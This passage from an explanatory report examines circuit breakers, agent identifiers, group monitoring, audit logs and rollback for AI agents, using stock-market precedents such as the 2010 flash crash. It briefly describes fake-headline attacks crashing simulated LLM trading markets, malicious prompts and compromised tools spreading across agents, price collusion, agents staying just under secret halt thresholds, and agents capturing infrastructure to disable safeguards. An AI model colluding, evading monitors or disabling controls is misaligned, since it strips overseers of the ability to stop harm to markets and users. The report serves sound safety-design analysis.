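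Her speech followed a request from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system. The committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In November committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Later that month the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

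According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still sees only limited use of agents in systemically important financial functions and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence. In a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

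Breeden's speech refers to Project Logos, which the Bank of England is running with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The project has agents based on language models manage portfolios in simulated financial markets, to learn which design features lead them to herd.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a university study, tested halts in a market of this kind. It first measured how three language models traded a single position. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

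The researchers then ran a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way the models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another test, with no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

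Limit-up/limit-down never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the fake headline, perhaps because its 15-second wait is too long for a burst of simultaneous orders. Two other controls removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the language model, and hard loss limits enforced outside the model. None of the 15 academic trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model.

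The result's relevance to real markets depends on how many traders in them would react so similarly. It still suggests placing the halt where orders leave the agent, as the market access rule does for brokers, because an agent that has misread the news may also misjudge whether to stop.

### When slowing agents stops a spread

In the fake-headline runs, all the agents reacted to the same news. A faulty instruction can instead spread from agent to agent, like an infection, and a speed limit can sometimes stop it. The calculation below is this report's own and uses invented numbers.

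Suppose a faulty agent contacts c other agents an hour, passes on the fault with probability p at each contact, and keeps going for D hours before someone stops it. The average number of agents it infects is

R = c × p × D

The cascade tends to grow if R is above 1, meaning that each faulty agent creates more than one other on average, and dies out if R is below 1.

| Case | Contacts an hour (c) | Chance of passing on the fault (p) | Hours until stopped (D) | R |
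|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 60 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| Contacts cut by half | 30 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Contacts cut to a quarter | 15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Messages filtered | 60 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faulty agents stopped sooner | 60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With R at 3, one faulty agent leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the total reaches 364 after five rounds. With R at 0.75, the expected total is only 4, including the first. A speed limit must bring contacts below 20 an hour to end the cascade. Halving them to 30 only slows it. Filtering messages could reduce R by the same amount without slowing healthy agents, if the filters were good enough.

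The result changes if a monitor stops each faulty agent after a fixed number of contacts. If that number is 60, R is 60 × 0.05 = 3 at any speed. At 15 contacts an hour, the agent takes four hours instead of one to do the same damage. Slowing agents therefore reduces the spread when detection depends on elapsed time, for example because a person has to notice the problem. Otherwise it only delays the spread, which is useful if someone uses the time to look for the fault. A complete pause also only delays the spread if no one finds the faulty agents before the restart, because they then carry on where they stopped.

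Averages can also hide the agents and services that spread a fault most. Using published rates of successful attacks, Wang and Saxena calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that only ten agents read, even if those agents ran the most resistant leading model in one benchmark. A limit on messages sent would count each post once, even though ten agents read it. Reid and colleagues describe how a compromised tool on a shared server could infect every agent that used it, even if the agents never contacted one another. A firebreak that made the tool available to only 50 agents would cap direct infections at 50, however fast the agents worked.

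### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

AI agents' activity has no equivalent of the S&P 500, which reduces millions of decisions to one number that everyone accepts. A tenfold rise in transactions between shopping agents could be a runaway loop or the first hour of a sale, and there aren't decades of records to help set a threshold. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing limits is difficult even for a single agent.

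The best reply is that price was never an ideal trigger. The market-wide breaker can't distinguish bad news from forced selling, and the order check that Knight lacked would not have needed a price. Agent operators can also measure things close to the harm, such as the credit left in a shared pool or the number of purchases that follow one customer instruction. This is a good argument for many narrow breakers but a weaker one for the system-wide pause, which would still need some overall measure of trouble.

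A halt also needs someone who can impose it. A company can stop its own agents, and a shared platform can write halts into its rules, but Reid and colleagues point out that no central party can enforce a shutdown across the open internet. The NYSE faced a milder form of this problem when it slowed trading in 2010.

However, agents may depend on services that are easier to control than the agents themselves. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network with this information could decline agents' purchases for an hour without locating the agents. Companies that run models for customers could similarly slow requests, though this would not affect agents running on downloaded models. Such measures would concentrate control in a few places, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captured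 the central infrastructure, including a group of agents, could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

Pauses in stock markets work best when they bring in buyers who see things differently. If most AI agents share a model, a pause may only delay what they were about to do. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and another in which more capable models acted more alike.

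An operator could restart agents in small groups, beginning with those that use different models or have human supervisors, and watch for the problem to return. This seems workable for tasks that can wait. In a financial market, though, the agents readmitted last might get the worst prices. An agent that expected this would have a reason to sell before the halt, as in the magnet effect.

Stopping an agent midway can cause harm. The agent may have cancelled a customer's old insurance policy but not yet bought the new one. It may also have delegated parts of the job to other agents, which will keep working unless the halt reaches them too. Tomašev and colleagues want operators to track delegated work and have procedures for resuming it safely, and the system-wide pause they propose would exempt essential activity. But it is hard to know in advance which activity is essential. In August 2015,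 pauses in the trading of individual stocks left traders unable to value the funds that held those stocks.

Halting agents between steps may be best. An operator could block new tasks, let short ones finish, and hold payments and contracts for the "clearance periods" that Reid and colleagues propose, during which a person can still intervene. Agents would take longer to halt this way, so a fault in an unfinished task would have more time to do damage. Any harmful step that had already taken effect would have to be rolled back.

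Someone might also trigger a halt on purpose, perhaps to disrupt a competitor. Pushing the S&P 500 down 7% would take enormous sums, but a burst of transactions between agents could be cheap to fake, especially for someone running thousands of agents under different names. A tiered breaker limits the gain if its first response affects only the agents behind the burst, but the operator then needs agent identifiers to tell that the same person runs them. Taxes on interactions would raise the cost of an attack, as would the deposits that Tomašev and colleagues want agents to forfeit for malicious behaviour.

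Both Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues would also keep the triggers secret, mainly so that agents cannot stay just below a threshold. Secrecy should also weaken the magnet effect and would make it harder to trigger a halt deliberately, though a patient attacker might still find the threshold by trial and error. But it would reduce the deterrence that the Brady task force expected from a known halt. Operators could limit that loss by publishing what happens in a halt and hiding only the exact thresholds.

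## Agent identifiers, monitoring and rollback

To slow only the agents behind a burst of activity, an operator has to identify them. After a halt, someone has to work out what the agents did and undo the harmful actions. US stock markets struggled with both tasks after the flash crash of 2010. Dozens of regulators took four months to reconstruct a few hours of trading, as Thomases wrote in *A Step in the Right Direction*. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had kept separate records that did not match and were sometimes wrong. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades, using a cutoff that traders had not known in advance.

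*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to find out who is using AI agents, where, why and how: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper cites the flash crash as an example of the feedback loops that agents could fall into, but it does not design a market-style circuit breaker. It calls for more research on the three measures and does not urge immediate adoption.

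### Identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier is a mark on an action showing that an AI agent took it, or which agent did. An image could carry a watermark, and a request to an online service could carry an extra line in its header. Someone has to decide which actions need a mark and who can see it. The mark on a payment, for example, might be visible to the bank, the other party or both.

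The most important choice for a circuit breaker is how specifically the mark should identify an agent. If it shows only that an agent made a purchase, a shop can count agents' purchases and cut off all agents. To cut off only the agents behind a surge, the shop needs a different identifier for each agent, and cryptography to stop other agents from copying it.

Unique identifiers would not reveal that one person was running a thousand agents under a thousand names. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss a separate step, "identity binding", in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. It verifies a person or company and links an agent to them. A shop dealing with the agent need not see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for an investigation, much as internet providers can give police information about their customers.

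A halt must also reach any helpers an agent has created, but the 2024 paper points out that there is no reliable way to tell when an agent has created one. An identifier could link each helper to the agent that created it, but only if the software that starts the helper attaches the link.

Chan and colleagues propose that an identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as the model the agent uses, its test results, the tools it can reach and the company that runs it. In their example, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the company to investigate the agent or shut it down. In a cascade, the name of the underlying model may be the most useful entry, because an operator restarting agents in small groups would need it to avoid readmitting many agents that use the model that failed.

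A card's value depends on how well its claims are checked. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from certification.

Existing tools can only partly identify agents. A login token can tie an agent's requests to a user, but only within one service. An internet address can change, and several users may share it. Standards bodies have started work on more general identifiers. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on how automated programs can cryptographically sign their web requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing requests the same year. In February 2026 the US standards agency,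 NIST, asked for comments on a project on agent identity and authorisation. If a signature identifies only the company running an agent, it would help a website decide whether to let the agent in, but would not distinguish a faulty agent from those the company runs for other customers.

### Monitoring groups of agents

Real-time monitoring means analysing agents' activity as it happens, usually with software because people could not keep up. Decisions must be immediate, so it works best for clear rules, such as a cap on usage or a ban on certain tools. It does not require keeping records, which matters because some AI companies promise not to log their business customers' activity.

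Some problems are visible only across many agents. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so could overload a bank's servers or crash a market. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to track which agents interact, and sending an alert when a measure of their collective activity crosses a threshold. For agents that might be colluding on prices, the measure could be how closely their prices move together.

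This would be a trigger, but the paper does not propose a halt in response. It describes a pause for a single agent that has gained a lot of influence, perhaps by making very large transactions or running many helpers. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for users, could pause the activity until it had verified that the user approved. Banks already suspend accounts in a similar way when they suspect fraud.

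Combining the two ideas would produce something close to a circuit breaker. Once collective activity crossed the threshold, the deployer would pause every agent involved and release each one when its user confirmed the action. That should stop agents that have misread their instructions or that an attacker has hijacked. It would do much less to stop agents that are doing exactly what their users want. For example, the mutual fund group whose sale set off the flash crash would have confirmed its order. Users may also stop reading the confirmation requests if they get too many, a problem that the 2025 paper raises about human oversight in general.

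The monitor must also see enough of the group. Suppose five companies run 80 agents each, all 400 agents start selling the same stock, and the threshold is 200. No company would count enough sellers among its own agents to reach the threshold, but the exchange that receives the orders could count all 400. A deployer can see everything its own agents do, while a service can see every agent that contacts it but not what those agents do elsewhere. A collective trigger therefore seems to belong with the service the agents are all using, unless rival deployers are willing to share their data in real time.

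### Logs and the consolidated audit trail

Activity logs are for investigating an incident after it happens. They can hold anything from a brief summary to every input and output. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could use them to model how a malfunction spreads from agent to agent. Logs may need to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late or the user may start a new agent with the old one's memory.

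Combining logs from different companies is the difficult part. US stock regulators spent fourteen years on a version of this problem. The SEC first proposed a consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the flash crash, according to its *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

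The audit trail records each order in US stocks and options from creation through any changes and rerouting to a trade or cancellation. Every firm that handles the order reports it with an identifier, and the central system uses these identifiers to link the reports into one history. A separate code lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers. Firms generally report by the next morning, so regulators can use the audit trail to explain a crash afterwards, but not to trigger a halt during one.

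The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budget first approved for 2025 was over $248 million, and even after savings the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One reason is that the system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, while the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion a year. A log of agents' messages could outgrow its budget in the same way. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reported that one of the savings came from deleting old data, which complicates the argument that logs should be kept long enough to catch delayed harms.

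The other long dispute is about privacy. The original design of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) included investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC waived the requirement to report social security numbers in 2020 and US investors' names and addresses in 2025, and made the removal of personal data permanent in January 2026. Critics still wanted retail investors' identifiers removed, and a leak of SEC case files in July strengthened their calls, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026).

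Regulators can still use the customer code to see that the same person is behind orders at several brokers, but must ask the brokers separately if they need a name. Chan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents, giving each party the least detail it needs and releasing identities only for a compelling reason. This limited information would also be enough for a circuit breaker, because an operator slowing a thousand agents with one owner needs to know that they share an owner, but not who the owner is.

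Privacy may be harder to protect with agents than with trades. A person's agent might book their medical appointments, read their email and do their shopping, so a full log of its activity would record much of that person's life. Attackers could also use leaked logs to find out which agents handle money and which websites those agents visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and funding it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most of their clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027. Accurate clocks matter because an investigator can't tell which firm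 reacted to which if their records put events in different orders. Agents' logs would have the same problem, but no regulator can require every company that runs agents to synchronize its clocks or use common identifiers.

A narrower system might be easier to start with. The SEC gives an identification number to any "large trader", defined as someone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month. Large traders must give the number to each of their brokers. A payment network could require identifiers only from people whose agents together spend more than a set amount. Such a rule wouldn't cover cascades among many small users, although the network could still see total spending rise.

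### Agents outside any deployer

The measures described so far rely mostly on the deployer, because it can see what its agents receive and send. But anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own computer, with no deployer to mark its actions or pause it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they use identifiers or monitoring. They also suggest that banks, shops and other services could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, though agents that can use ordinary websites might get around this. The 2025 paper adds that people and other agents who deal with a locally run agent could report incidents that no intermediary had seen.

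Both measures would give a few companies more power. A handful of companies provide most cloud computing, so the 2024 paper warns that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If banks accepted agents only from certified deployers, users would have to put up with whatever those deployers charged or recorded.

One remedy the paper discusses is free certificates for anyone's agent, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites certificates for secure connections. This would let people run their own agents without being shut out, but free and anonymous certificates would also let an attacker collect thousands of identifiers, which identity binding is meant to prevent. A workable system probably needs cheap identifiers for ordinary use and a verified owner for agents that move large sums or act in large numbers.

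### Undoing what agents did

Rollback means voiding or undoing an action after an agent has taken it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes several uses. A company could reverse a payment that a faulty agent made. The administrators of a messaging system could delete a malicious prompt that agents were passing to one another before more agents read it. Two people could let their agents trade on the condition that a neutral monitor reverses the deal if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other.

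Chan and colleagues point out that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, while rollback helps even if few adopt it. For example, a company with rollback can restore its own database after an agent deletes the wrong records, even if no other company has it. The paper cites a 2024 system by Patil and colleagues that can return to a previously saved state.

STRATUS, a 2025 system from researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM, uses agents to repair faults in cloud software. If a repair leaves the software in a worse state, the system undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of test faults, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many as earlier repair agents. The comparison is between whole systems, so undo may account for only part of the gain. The tests also suit rollback unusually well, because one operator controls everything the agents change.

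A rollback can do harm if nobody has found the cause of the fault. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff attempted a rollback by removing the new software from seven servers, which made those servers faulty too.

Reversal is much harder once an action involves someone outside the company. Online merchants may resist it, because they cannot predict demand if agents' orders are often reversed. Stock markets ran into this problem after the flash crash, when exchanges and FINRA cancelled the roughly 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Many traders later complained to the CFTC and SEC about the 60% cutoff and how opaque the process behind it was.

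If a stock was at $40 before the crash, the cutoff on the way down was $16. An investor who sold in panic at $15 got the shares back, but one who sold at $17 did not. Suppose a trading firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them at $30 as the price recovered, for an apparent profit of $15,000. The exchange then cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, because $30 was within the cutoff. The firm now owed 1,000 shares it did not have, and if it bought them at $40, it lost $10,000.

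A firm that fears having one of two offsetting trades cancelled, and being left with the other, has a reason to stop buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set the cutoffs for cancelling trades in advance. In an event affecting 20 or more stocks, for example, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Clearer rules let a firm work out which trades are at risk, though it can still be left with only one of the two.

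Agents' transactions could form longer chains. If a shopping agent pays a supplier, and the supplier's agent immediately spends the money on parts, reversing the first payment leaves the supplier short. The supplier may then try to cancel its own order, setting off a cascade of cancellations. Holding payments for a short clearance period avoids most of this, because a payment can be reversed before anyone spends the money. After that period, compensating the people who lost out may do less damage than unwinding the whole chain, but identifying them would require logs from every company in the chain.

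Rollback cannot undo some actions, such as a robot injuring a person or an agent emailing a trade secret to a competitor. For such actions, a check beforehand is far more useful than any repair afterward.

Easy rollbacks could also make people careless. Chan and colleagues warn that if the rollback system's operator bore the cost of mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users would have less reason to watch their agents. They suggest treating rollback like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of each loss. Suppose an agent makes ten wrong $200 payments a year. If reversals are free, the user has no financial reason to check the payments. If each reversal costs the user $50, checking that prevents half the mistakes saves $250 a year. A higher charge would encourage more checking but also discourage users from reporting small errors, which may be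 the first sign that many agents share a fault.
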